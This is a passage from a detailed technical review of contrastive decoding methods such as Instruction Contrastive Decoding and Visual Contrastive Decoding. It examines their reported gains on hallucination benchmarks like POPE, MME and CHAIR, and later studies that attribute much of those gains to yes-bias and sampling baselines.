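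Whether the disturbed prompt keeps the real instruction also matters. When Kim and colleagues put the opposite instruction before the real one, Tk-XL's predictions on the two-label tasks became less extreme but didn't switch to the other label. On MMLU, contrasting with this prompt raised Tk-XL's score by only 0.3 points, lowered Tk-Large's by 0.3 and raised OpenSNI-7B's by 1.0. ICD later used the same arrangement for images.

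### Worked examples and random sampling

ID helped less when the prompt already included worked examples. With two examples and λ at 0.2, the opposite instruction raised Tk-XL from 54.34 to 54.80 and Tk-Large from 47.63 to 48.08. Kim and colleagues suggest that the examples had already fixed many of the errors that ID would otherwise correct. When they also put the examples in the disturbed prompt, Tk-Large fell to 47.01, below its normal score. A model can often infer the task from examples, so the disturbed pass may have favoured many right answers, which the subtraction would then penalise.

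Other forms of contrast may suit such prompts better. *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (2025) uses contrast to strengthen the link between the example inputs and their labels. Accuracy rose by more than 1.5 points on the Llama and Qwen2 models across seven language-understanding tasks.

With sampling, ID lowered performance instead of raising it. Tk-XL scored 43.17 with normal sampling, but about 41.6 with either the null or the random-word version of ID. The researchers attribute the drop to the flatter probabilities that the subtraction produces.

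The sampling settings probably made the loss larger. Both methods used a temperature of 0.7. Where ID's two passes agree, subtracting 0.3 of the noisy logits leaves 0.7 of the original ones, which exactly cancels the temperature. ID was therefore sampling at an effective temperature close to 1, while normal sampling stayed at 0.7. A temperature of about 0.5 for ID would have been a fairer match.

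### Repeating the test on other models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of ICD, repeated the main test in *Achieving Stronger Generation via Simple Contrastive Tuning*. They ran the opposite instruction on the same 119 tasks with six models. Five improved, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and the largest, with 13 billion parameters, lost 0.2. The average gain was about half a point. Kim and colleagues had found that larger models gained slightly more, but that didn't hold here.

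In Wang and colleagues' test, Alpaca-7B gained only 1.0 point, compared with 7.8 in Kim and colleagues' original study. Wang and colleagues used a different copy of the model and Alpaca's own prompt layout, and its normal score was 35.97 instead of 23.61. When Kim and colleagues tested Alpaca with worked examples, it started from a similarly high score, 37.06, and gained 0.7. The 7.8-point gain therefore seems to depend on an unusually low starting score.

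ID did worse on open-ended requests. When Wang and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges which of two replies is better, it lowered the win rate of all three models by 3 to 14 points. This drop would not have shown up in either team's task scores, because Rouge-L mostly gives high scores to short answers close to a reference.

Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune ID carefully. Their method replaces the noisy instruction with 20 prompt vectors, which needn't correspond to any words, and trains them so that subtracting the resulting scores makes correct answers more likely. This method beat ID on all six models and corrected more of the confident errors that ID didn't fix. An effective disturbed prompt evidently doesn't have to be an instruction that a person could read, although this one also had the benefit of training on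 correct answers.

### When the instruction conflicts with memory

The wording of the instruction mattered more in a test on newer models. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested an opposite instruction on four Qwen3 models released in 2025, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models by late 2026 standards. The models had to answer a question from a passage in the prompt. The normal instruction told the model to use the passage, and the opposite one was "Answer the question using your own knowledge and ignore the passage". The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the sentence that specified the answer's format.

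Some passages contradicted a fact the model had probably memorised. For example, one passage named the wrong actor for a Star Wars character, and the model was supposed to answer with that actor. Averaged over the six models, the contrast raised scores on these altered passages by 5.8 points and left scores on ordinary passages unchanged. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Lee and colleagues used sampling. They also added the difference at a strength of 2, which is equivalent to 0.67 in plain subtraction, more than twice ID's usual setting, but their two prompts differed by only one sentence.

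The effect was so selective because switching to the opposite instruction changed the model's predictions more when the passage contradicted its memory. The switch typically made the model's chosen tokens about 31% less probable in that case, but only about 14% less probable with the original passage. If the passage and the memory agree, both instructions lead to the same answer and there is little to subtract. Copying from the passage also works better than in the original ID, because the disturbed prompt tells the model to ignore the passage, so words from the passage tend to lose probability there and gain from the contrast.

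On altered passages, contrasting the models' predictions under the ordinary instruction with those under its opposite helped more than a better prompt did. Telling the models to follow the passage even if it contradicted what they knew raised the score on one set of questions from 56.9 to 60.3, while the contrast raised it to 64.3.

The results varied widely between models. Qwen3-1.7B lost 1.1 points on altered passages and 3.3 on ordinary ones, while the larger Qwen3 models gained 5.6 to 7.0 on altered passages. A very small model may not follow the opposite instruction well enough for the contrast to work. The average change on ordinary passages was zero, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.3 points and Mistral-7B gained 6.1. Part of Mistral's gain came from shorter answers, which the scoring rewards.

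Lee and colleagues also compared using a misleading instruction with using no instruction in the contrasting prompt. They asked models to finish a famous quotation with a specified word instead of the usual ending. Normal sampling succeeded 66.0% of the time. Contrasting with a prompt that had no instruction raised this to 69.1%, and contrasting with one that specified the usual ending raised it to 72.7%. Specifying an unrelated ending from another example worked almost as well, at 72.0%. Changing only the specified word thus produced roughly twice the gain of deleting the instruction, whereas in Kim and colleagues' tests deletion had produced most of the benefit.

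## Does contrasting with a confusing instruction reduce hallucination in image-reading models?

Wang and colleagues posted their paper on Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) in March 2024 and published it that August in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They wanted to reduce hallucination in vision-language models without the extra labelled data, further training or output-correcting software that earlier remedies needed. They tested ICD mainly on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, two 2023 models that use the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna to write their answers. ICD raised the overall scores of both.

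### How a vision-language model reads an image

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, known as its features. A connector converts the features into a form the language model can process alongside the prompt's tokens. The language model then writes the answer.

One kind of connector is the Q-Former (Querying Transformer), introduced in 2023 with the BLIP-2 model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that a Q-Former has a small, fixed number of queries, such as 32 or 64, whose values it learns in training. Each query combines features from the whole image into a single summary. The language model receives only these summaries, placed before the prompt text, so it doesn't receive any detail the queries miss.

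BLIP-2's queries extract the same summaries from an image whatever the user asks. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the instruction to the Q-Former as well as to the language model, so the queries interact with the instruction's words and can pick out the features that suit the task. When the Q-Former did not receive the instruction, the Vicuna-7B version's score fell from 52.2 to 36.8 on a set of video questions, but only from 49.2 to 48.2 on GQA, a set of questions about photographs.

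ICD uses the same link. When the Q-Former receives "You are a confused object detector", its queries interact with different words and may summarise the image differently. According to PostMindLab's documentation for the released code, the aim is to extract vague and incomplete visual features. A longer version of the prefix includes a request for "a fuzzy overview or impression of the image".

The prefix can go to the Q-Former alone, so the language model receives the user's original question in both passes but a different image summary in each. ICD then works much like Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), which adds noise to the picture, even though ICD changes only words.

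### Prefixes that increase hallucination

Before testing the contrast, Wang and colleagues checked whether role prefixes made a model hallucinate more. They used validation images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. They gave the model each image with the plain instruction alone, or with an encouraging or confusing role in front of it. They then measured how often it mentioned absent objects, for both the most common objects in the collection and those that often appear with a dining table.

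The confusing role raised both rates the most. Encouraging roles also raised them, even though the researchers wrote these roles to strengthen the match between image and text.

Models tend to invent common objects even without a prefix. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that about half of the objects invented by four models, including MiniGPT-4, were among the ten most frequent in the MSCOCO image dataset. (This is a different group from the developers of contrastive decoding.) Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a prefix makes the model less certain how the image and text correspond, so it relies more on which objects usually appear in its training images.

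The encouraging roles show that the word "confused" can't be the whole cause. InstructBLIP's developers trained it with 10 to 15 instruction templates for each task, and a sentence assigning it a role may have been unlike anything its Q-Former had learned to handle. Caption length could also have contributed, since a longer description gives a model more chances to mention something that isn't in the image, but the researchers don't report the lengths.

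Whatever the cause, ICD works only if the disturbed pass favours the same wrong objects as the normal pass. This experiment doesn't test that, because it counts errors in captions written separately under each prompt.

### Yes-or-no questions about objects

The main test was POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues devised. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Each set has 500 images with six questions per image, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. POPE is still used, for instance in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026).

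POPE has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version uses randomly chosen objects, the popular version uses the most frequent objects in the image collection, and the adversarial version uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The table shows percentage accuracy on MSCOCO images.

| Model and version | Normal decoding | VCD | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
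| InstructBLIP, random | 80.71 | 84.53 | 86.43 |
| InstructBLIP, popular | 78.22 | 81.47 | 82.93 |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 75.84 | 79.56 | 80.87 |
| MiniGPT-4, random | 67.04 | 69.60 | 73.51 |
| MiniGPT-4, popular | 60.89 | 62.91 | 67.61 |
| MiniGPT-4, adversarial | 59.42 | 62.07 | 64.36 |

On the random version, InstructBLIP answered about 172 more of the 3,000 questions correctly with ICD. Wang and colleagues also ran all three versions on images from two other collections, A-OKVQA and GQA. Across the nine combinations of version and collection, ICD raised accuracy by an average of 4.9 points for InstructBLIP and 4.7 for MiniGPT-4.

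A model can lose accuracy by saying that an absent object is present or by missing a present one, and only the first error is hallucination. Because half the questions concern absent objects, the published accuracy and recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms) are enough to calculate how often each error occurred. On MSCOCO's random version, InstructBLIP said that roughly 267 of the 1,500 absent objects were present with normal decoding, and roughly 118 with ICD. It also confirmed slightly more of the present objects with ICD. Most of its accuracy gain therefore came from fewer hallucinations.

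The same calculation gives a less favourable result for MiniGPT-4. On the adversarial questions about A-OKVQA images, ICD raised its accuracy from 58.9% to 60.7% but also made it hallucinate more. The share of absent objects that it wrongly accepted rose by about five points, to more than half. Accuracy improved only because ICD made the model answer "yes" more often, which raised the share of present objects it confirmed from 69% to 78%.

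### Counting, position and colour

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader test with 14 subtasks, ranging from recognising film posters to translation and arithmetic. Each image comes with two questions, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". The score for a subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images for which both answers are correct, so the maximum is 200. Guessing at random would score 75 on average, and always answering "yes" would score 50.

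Wang and colleagues used four of the subtasks to measure hallucination. These are the scores for InstructBLIP.

| Subtask | Normal decoding | VCD | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 135.00 | 123.33 | 136.67 |
| Count | 53.33 | 81.67 | 90.00 |
| Position | 56.67 | 55.00 | 76.67 |
| Colour | 93.33 | 106.67 | 123.33 |
| Total | 338.33 | 366.67 | 426.67 |

Almost all of ICD's 88-point gain came from count, position and colour. It added less than two points on existence, the subtask most like POPE and closest to the problem of invented objects. InstructBLIP's normal scores for count and position were worse than random guessing, and ICD raised position only just above that level. MiniGPT-4's total rose from 150.00 to 230.01, but its score on each of the four subtasks remained below 75.

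These totals vary a lot between runs. Leng and colleagues ran InstructBLIP on the same four subtasks five times with normal sampling, and its total averaged 380.33, with a standard deviation of about 40. Wang and colleagues' baseline of 338.33 is about one standard deviation below that average, which makes ICD's gain look larger than it would against the average itself.

### Invented objects in captions

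Yes-or-no tests can't show what a model invents when it describes a picture in its own words. Researchers often measure this with CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). CHAIR compares the objects named in a caption with those known to be in the image and gives two percentages:

object level = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

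sentence level = captions with an invented object ÷ all captions

Suppose ten captions mention 50 objects in total, and five of those objects are invented, all in the same two captions. The object-level score is then 10% (5 of 50) and the sentence-level score is 20% (2 of 10). Lower scores are better.

On the MSCOCO validation set, ICD reduced InstructBLIP's sentence-level score from 20.0% to 15.2% and its object-level score from 10.7% to 8.0%, a drop of about a quarter in each. VCD reduced the same scores to 18.2% and 9.3%. On a separate sample of 500 MSCOCO images, ICD reduced the sentence-level score from 21.4% to 14.4% and the object-level score from 12.2% to 7.7%, a drop of about a third or more in each.

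Wang and colleagues added the CHAIR results in a revision. The March version had relied on selected examples to evaluate longer answers. In one, InstructBLIP described Jack and Rose embracing on the ship in *Titanic* as two women, but with ICD it correctly described a man and a woman. Selected examples like this illustrate the kind of error ICD can correct but don't measure how often it does so.

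CHAIR covers only a fixed set of MSCOCO objects and their synonyms, according to *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025). It therefore misses invented objects outside that list, as well as mistakes about colour or position.

CHAIR scores also depend heavily on the wording of the request and the length of the caption. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, another vision-language model from 2023, for a "short caption" and then for a "brief description". The second request made captions about 40% longer on average. It nearly doubled the sentence-level score, from 32.7% to 62.7%, and raised the object-level score from 10.5% to 18.8%. A decoding method could therefore improve its CHAIR scores partly by making captions shorter or more cautious. Wang and colleagues' results can't rule this out, because they report neither caption lengths nor how many of the objects in each image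 the captions mentioned.

### Confusing the instruction or distorting the picture

ICD was more accurate than VCD in all nine POPE combinations for both models. For InstructBLIP, its lead averaged 1.1 points but was less than a tenth of a point on the adversarial questions about A-OKVQA and GQA images.

Wang and colleagues appear to have taken InstructBLIP's accuracy scores for normal decoding and VCD from Leng and colleagues, since 17 of the 18 match to two decimal places. Leng and colleagues averaged five runs, and their accuracy scores for VCD on A-OKVQA's adversarial questions had a standard deviation of 0.67 points. ICD's lead of 0.09 points on those questions is therefore no evidence that it is better. Wang and colleagues don't report how much their own scores varied.

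The two papers' results conflict on whether ICD or VCD scores higher on the MME hallucination subtasks. With InstructBLIP, Wang and colleagues report a total of 426.67 for ICD and 366.67 for VCD. Leng and colleagues report an average of 447.67 for VCD with the same model, which would put it ahead of ICD. The test conditions may have differed, so the ranking remains unsettled.

With MiniGPT-4, ICD beat normal decoding on all 14 MME subtasks and beat VCD on all but position, where the two tied. With InstructBLIP, VCD did better than ICD on reading text, recognising landmarks, common-sense reasoning and translation. Which method did better also varied outside MME, as measured by CIDEr, which scores how closely answers match reference answers. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, VCD scored 0.71, ICD 0.69 and normal decoding 0.56. On OK-VQA, where the questions require outside knowledge,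 ICD scored 0.40, VCD 0.35 and normal decoding 0.28.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the tasks where VCD did better require the model to distinguish fine visual detail. This is plausible for tasks that involve reading text. Noise makes the words in a picture harder to read, so contrasting the noisy picture with the clear one favours answers that depend on reading them. A confusing role may leave the words almost as readable, so subtracting its predictions would favour those answers less.

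ICD saves the second run of the image encoder that VCD needs. Wang and colleagues also call ICD simpler because VCD needs diffusion models to distort the image, which overstates the difference. Leng and colleagues use the noise-adding process from diffusion models, but they don't have to run an image-generating model.

The researchers also combined the methods. They applied VCD under the plain instruction and again under the confusing one, then contrasted the two results. VCD needs two passes each time, so the combination needs four predictions for every token.

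The combination did better than ICD alone on colour, posters, landmarks, text reading, common-sense reasoning and translation. It did worse on counting, position, artwork, calculation and reasoning about computer code. This inconsistency suggests that the two methods correct some of the same errors or cause new ones.

### Where the prefix goes

Wang and colleagues tested the prefix in the Q-Former's instruction, the language model's instruction and both, using POPE's random questions on GQA images. All three improved InstructBLIP, and using the prefix only in the Q-Former's instruction helped most.

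ICD also helped LLaVA-1.5, which has no Q-Former and passes image features to the language model through a simple projection. The prefix could therefore go only into the language model's prompt, and the gain was smaller than when InstructBLIP's Q-Former received the prefix. InstructBLIP showed the same weaker effect when only its language model received it.

Many newer vision-language models, like LLaVA, have no Q-Former that reads the instruction, so the prefix can't change which image features reach the language model. If the image comes before the text, the prefix also can't change how the language model processes the image, because the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The prefix can then affect only how the model uses the image when it writes the answer. ICD may still help these models, but its results on InstructBLIP probably overstate the benefit.

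MiniGPT-4's results make it less likely that ICD's gains come from the Q-Former. According to Dai and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 reuses BLIP-2's Q-Former, which doesn't receive the instruction. Unless Wang and colleagues modified it, the prefix could have affected MiniGPT-4's answers only through the language model. Yet ICD's average gain on POPE was almost as large for MiniGPT-4 as for InstructBLIP. Changing the image features may matter less than the placement test suggests, or MiniGPT-4's gains may have another cause, such as its greater tendency to answer "yes". The placement test used only one set of questions, so it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

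### A baseline that used sampling

Wang and colleagues used sampling in every experiment, including the normal baseline. They set top-p, an option that can exclude unlikely tokens, to 1, which excludes none. Only ICD and VCD had the plausibility constraint, which removes unlikely tokens. The paper has no greedy decoding baseline, and Leng and colleagues' main results also use a sampling baseline.

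The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters a great deal for yes-or-no questions. Suppose an object is absent and the model gives "no" a probability of 70% and "yes" 30%. Greedy decoding always answers correctly, while sampling is wrong 30% of the time. If the contrast raises "no" to 90%, sampling is wrong only 10% of the time, so its accuracy on such questions rises by 20 points even though the model already favoured the right answer.

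A gain under sampling can therefore come from correcting the model's preferred answer or from making the model give that answer more consistently. Greedy decoding already makes the model's answers more consistent without a disturbed pass, so ICD must outperform greedy decoding to show that it corrects the preferred answer.

Baseline scores on POPE can vary between studies. In the original POPE study, Li and colleagues reported 88.73% for InstructBLIP and 77.83% for MiniGPT-4 on MSCOCO's random version, without any contrast. Wang and colleagues obtained lower scores with ICD, at 86.43% and 73.51%. MiniGPT-4's original scores were also higher than its ICD scores on the popular and adversarial versions. InstructBLIP did better with ICD on those two, reaching 80.87% on the adversarial version, compared with 74.37% in the original study.

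The two studies may have used different images, prompts or copies of the models, so these figures can't isolate the effect of sampling. To do that, researchers need to compare the same model's answers to the same questions under greedy decoding, with and without the contrast. Researchers made such comparisons in 2025.

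## Do the gains on yes-or-no image questions survive simple controls?

Most of the gains disappear on the models researchers have checked. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, NeurIPS 2025) traced the higher POPE scores to two causes unrelated to detecting invented objects. Contrast can push a model's answers towards "yes", which raises accuracy if the model was saying "yes" too rarely. The plausibility constraint also brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, which suits questions with only two possible answers.

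They tested VCD, ICD and a third method, Self-Introspective Decoding (SID), on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on QwenVL. Huo, Xu and colleagues had developed SID in *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) because they thought disturbing the whole image or instruction added too much noise. SID's disturbed pass starts from the normal image and prompt, but after the model's early layers it keeps only the parts of the image that received the least attention.

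### A shift towards "yes"

The first tests used greedy decoding, so a method could raise accuracy only by changing the model's most probable answer. The table gives percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two POPE sets, where half the correct answers are "yes".

| Method | Accuracy, MSCOCO random | Accuracy, GQA adversarial | "Yes" answers, MSCOCO random | "Yes" answers, GQA adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
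| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 80.9 | 39.2 | 54.0 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 78.0 | 46.4 | 63.3 |
| SID | 87.9 | 79.9 | 42.3 | 57.8 |
| ICD | 86.3 | 80.9 | 38.2 | 52.0 |

VCD made LLaVA answer "yes" more often on both sets. That helped on the MSCOCO questions, where LLaVA had answered "yes" too rarely, and hurt on the GQA questions, where it had answered "yes" too often. SID had the same effects on a smaller scale.

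VCD also made the model hallucinate more on both sets of questions. The figures in the table imply that the share of absent objects wrongly identified as present rose from about 2% to 8% on MSCOCO and from 23% to 35% on GQA. Accuracy on the MSCOCO hallucination test still rose because the model also correctly identified 85% of the objects that were present, up from 76%.

### Why a noisy image favours "yes"

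Yin and colleagues also looked at the disturbed pass on its own. With the noisy image, LLaVA said "yes" to only 28.2% of the MSCOCO questions and 41.3% of the GQA questions. Noise hides objects, so the model more often answers that they aren't there. On MSCOCO it confirmed only 55% of the objects that were present, and it accepted slightly fewer absent ones than it did with the clear image. The disturbed pass was supposed to bring out hallucinations, but it mostly missed real objects. (The figures for SID's disturbed pass on MSCOCO contain an error. They combine a "yes" rate of 23.6% with an accuracy of 79.0%, but a model that says "yes" that rarely can score at most 73.6% on a balanced set.)

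Subtracting a pass that leans towards "no" shifts the answer towards "yes". Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 0.5 points with the clear image and by 2.0 with the noisy one. Adding the difference at λ = 1 doubles the first lead and subtracts the second, which leaves "yes" ahead by 1.0. At this strength, a "no" becomes a "yes" whenever the noise more than doubles its lead. The change corrects a missed object if the object is in the picture and creates a hallucination if it isn't.

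An example from the paper shows the same weakness outside yes-or-no questions. LLaVA wrongly answered that a picture showed four uncut fruits. As the noise increased, its answer fell to three, then two, then zero. VCD left the answer at four, because the disturbed pass favoured smaller numbers and so gave no reason to lower the score of "four". Yin and colleagues suggest that the model failed to connect the word "uncut" with what was in the picture, whereas VCD is based on the assumption that such errors come from expectations about language.

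### Sham methods that only favour "yes"

Yin and colleagues built two sham methods to check whether a shift towards "yes" was enough to produce the gains. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. Neither adds information about the image. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on MSCOCO with greedy decoding, followed by its "yes" rate in brackets.

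| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 (39.2) | 85.8 (40.4) | 83.6 (42.6) |
| VCD | 88.6 (46.4) | 86.2 (48.8) | 81.9 (53.1) |
| SID | 87.9 (42.4) | 85.1 (45.1) | 82.3 (47.9) |
| Prompt asking for "yes" | 87.6 (40.2) | 86.2 (41.6) | 83.7 (44.0) |
| "Yes" in close cases | 89.6 (44.2) | 87.3 (46.5) | 83.6 (50.1) |

Forcing "yes" in close cases beat VCD in all nine combinations of three models and three versions of the MSCOCO questions, and the prompt beat SID in eight of the nine. A POPE gain of this size is therefore not evidence that a method recognises hallucinations, although two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

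Results on the other image collections show that VCD does more than shift the balance between "yes" and "no" answers. On A-OKVQA and GQA, it scored below greedy decoding in all 12 comparisons using LLaVA models. In some of these, the model had answered "yes" too rarely under greedy decoding, so a simple shift toward "yes" should have helped. For example, on A-OKVQA's random questions, forcing "yes" in close cases raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's "yes" rate from 45.1% to 51.3% and its accuracy from 88.6% to 89.0%. VCD raised the "yes" rate by about the same amount, to 52.0%, but lowered accuracy to 86.8%, evidently because it changed correct answers that the simpler rule did not.

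Bendre and colleagues later tested a simpler control on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 9,000 MSCOCO questions. They added the same constant to the lead of "yes" over "no" on every question. The best constant, about 0.84, made the model answer "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" exceeded 30% instead of 50%. This raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, while VCD and ICD scored 85.0% and SID 85.9%. They chose the constant using the same questions they scored, but this gives it only a slight advantage, because a single number can't be fitted closely to 9,000 answers.

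They also replaced each method's adjustments, which varied from question to question, with that method's average adjustment. Any information about a particular image would have to be in that variation, yet removing it raised VCD's accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5% and SID's from 85.9% to 86.4%. For ICD, removing it lowered accuracy by 0.11 points, or about ten questions out of 9,000.

### ICD under greedy decoding

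The shift towards "yes" doesn't explain ICD's gains. In the greedy tests above, ICD made LLaVA say "yes" slightly less often, and Bendre and colleagues found the same (from 41.3% to 40.0%). ICD's greedy results come from the April version of Yin and colleagues' paper, where they noted that it brought no improvement and set it aside. The final version leaves ICD out of all the greedy tests, including the comparison with the sham methods.

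ICD also gains very little over greedy decoding. On GQA's adversarial questions, it reduced the share of absent objects that the model accepted from about 23% to 21%, but the model also rejected more objects that were present, by the same number. A year earlier, Huo and colleagues had compared ICD with greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that it lost 0.9 points on MSCOCO's random questions and gained 0.9 on the adversarial ones. In all three studies, ICD's accuracy differed from greedy decoding's by less than a point. Its developers had reported average gains of almost five points over sampling, on different models.

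### What the constraint does to sampling

The second argument applies directly to ICD. Yin and colleagues give the example of asking LLaVA-1.5-7B whether there is a cell phone in a picture that has none. The model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. With β at 0.1, the constraint's cutoff is a tenth of 91.2%, or 9.12%. "Yes" is just below the cutoff and is removed, so sampling always gives "no", even without any contrast.

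The model was only just confident enough for this to happen. The constraint would keep a wrong answer with a probability of 20%, and sampling would still pick it a fifth of the time. The constraint should therefore bring sampling only partway to greedy decoding, and the scores match this. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy. All columns except the last use sampling, and the three contrast methods include the constraint.

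| Questions | Sampling | Constraint alone | ICD | VCD | SID | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO random | 83.6 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| MSCOCO popular | 82.4 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| MSCOCO adversarial | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 83.6 |
| GQA random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 89.4 |
| GQA popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 84.0 |
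| GQA adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 80.9 |

The constraint alone closed about half the gap between sampling and greedy decoding on MSCOCO, and between a fifth and a third of it on GQA. Yin and colleagues say the constraint reduces sampling to greedy decoding, which overstates its effect at β = 0.1. They also put the improvement on GQA at about 2.5%, but their table shows 1.2 to 1.6 points.

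The evidence against ICD is still strong. In 21 comparisons across three models, it never beat the constraint alone. Greedy decoding, which takes half as much computation as ICD, outscored it by 1.2 to 5.9 points in all 18 comparisons on the LLaVA models.

Some of these results look doubtful. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO and A-OKVQA, ICD and the constraint alone have identical figures on every measure in all six sets. Two separate sampling runs would almost never match so exactly. The contrast may not have been switched on, or someone may have copied the figures from one row to another. The conclusion doesn't depend on these six sets, since ICD scored lower than the constraint alone in 13 of the other 15 comparisons and tied in two.

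The constraint explains less of VCD's gains. VCD beat the constraint alone in all nine GQA comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Part of this advantage may come from the contrast making sampling less random. Adding the difference widens the gap between "yes" and "no" whenever that gap is smaller in the disturbed pass than in the normal one, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With the LLaVA models, VCD still scored below greedy decoding on every GQA set.

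Huo and colleagues had already run the opposite control in 2024, keeping the contrast and removing the constraint. Normal sampling scored 84.9% on MSCOCO's random questions and 78.7% on the adversarial ones. ICD scored 86.9% and 79.1% with the constraint but only 82.7% and 75.4% without it, so the contrast alone made the answers worse. Some of that loss may come from absurd tokens that the constraint would have removed rather than from wrong choices between "yes" and "no". SID scored above normal sampling even without the constraint, at 87.2% and 82.2%, so the constraint can't account for its gains in that test.

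Leng and colleagues adopted the constraint mainly to keep out implausible tokens, but they also noted that it strengthens confidence in straightforward decisions. In their main comparison with plain sampling, they still applied the constraint only to VCD.

Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern on MME, the broader set of yes-or-no questions, though they didn't test ICD there. On its perception subtasks, sampling scored 1,282. The constraint alone raised this to 1,392, more than VCD (1,362) or SID (1,365). Greedy decoding scored 1,475, and adding VCD or SID to it lowered the score to about 1,390.

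### Do later results answer the criticism?

The responses have come mainly from developers of newer methods, who have added controls to their own tests. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most direct response in *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* Their method, SIRA, contrasts the normal pass with one whose later layers have no access to the image. On GQA's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5 already answered "yes" more than half the time. SIRA raised that rate by 4.3 points, yet accuracy also rose, from 75.1% to 79.6%. Rebalancing the answers can't explain this gain, because SIRA made the imbalance worse.

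Sampling might explain the gain instead. SIRA uses greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, but its baseline of 75.1% exactly matches the score Yin and colleagues obtained on those questions with sampling. Their score with greedy decoding was 80.9%, higher than SIRA's. If the baseline used sampling, the switch to greedy decoding could account for the whole gain, and the extra "yes" answers could then have reduced it. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) repeats its tests on LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding throughout and reports that its gains persist. However, it tests a different kind of intervention, so its result doesn't show that ICD's gains would persist too.

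Results on newer models give some independent support to the first argument. *Revisit What You See* (2025) compares VCD with greedy decoding on three models. On MSCOCO's random questions, VCD lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 87.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 94.5% to 93.0% for InternVL3. It raised accuracy only for Qwen2.5-VL, from 84.1% to 84.6%. That model was almost always right when it answered "yes" but missed nearly a third of the objects that were present, so its accuracy could improve the most from answering "yes" more often.

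The strongest evidence against a constant push towards "yes" comes from Huo and colleagues. In their tests with greedy decoding, VCD lowered accuracy on MSCOCO's random questions and raised it on the adversarial ones, from 79.3% to 80.9%. Yin and colleagues found the reverse. The scores from Huo and colleagues imply that LLaVA said "yes" to about 58% of the adversarial questions without VCD and about 50% with it. The share of absent objects that LLaVA said were present fell from roughly 29% to 20%. VCD therefore reduced hallucinations in this test, although a constant push towards "no" might have done the same.

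The two teams used the same model and the same kind of questions, yet one baseline leaned towards "yes" and the other towards "no". Differences in the prompt or in the software that reads the answers could explain this. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined a shortcut that compares the scores of the tokens "yes" and "no" instead of reading what the model writes. LLaVA-1.5-7B writes "Yes" or "No" with a capital letter and a preceding space, and these are different tokens. In 9,000 greedy answers, it never produced either of the tokens that the shortcut compares.

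On the adversarial questions, the shortcut raised the apparent "yes" rate from 45% to 76% without changing the model's answers. It also lowered F1 by 6.1 points. F1 combines how often the "yes" answers are right with how many of the present objects they cover. Of the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed, five reported gains smaller than this drop on the same questions, and none stated how the answers were read. This doesn't show that any of them used the shortcut, and a gain is still informative if both sets of answers were read in the same way. Jayakumar and Thilak also tried nine corrections of their own, three of them contrastive, and none beat greedy decoding.

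The controls that included ICD used LLaVA and QwenVL, whereas its developers' main tests used InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. This difference matters most for InstructBLIP, because its Q-Former receives the confusing prefix and can extract different features from the image. The constraint alone added at most two points on LLaVA, less than half of ICD's average gain of 4.9 on InstructBLIP. However, InstructBLIP may have put less probability on its preferred answers, which would give both the constraint and greedy decoding more errors to remove. On MSCOCO's random questions, ICD reduced both InstructBLIP's false "yes" answers and its false "no" answers. A simple shift towards "yes" can't explain this, but either less random sampling or a real reduction in hallucination would. A comparison using greedy decoding on InstructBLIP would help to separate these two explanations.

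## Does the subtracted signal track what the model is inventing?

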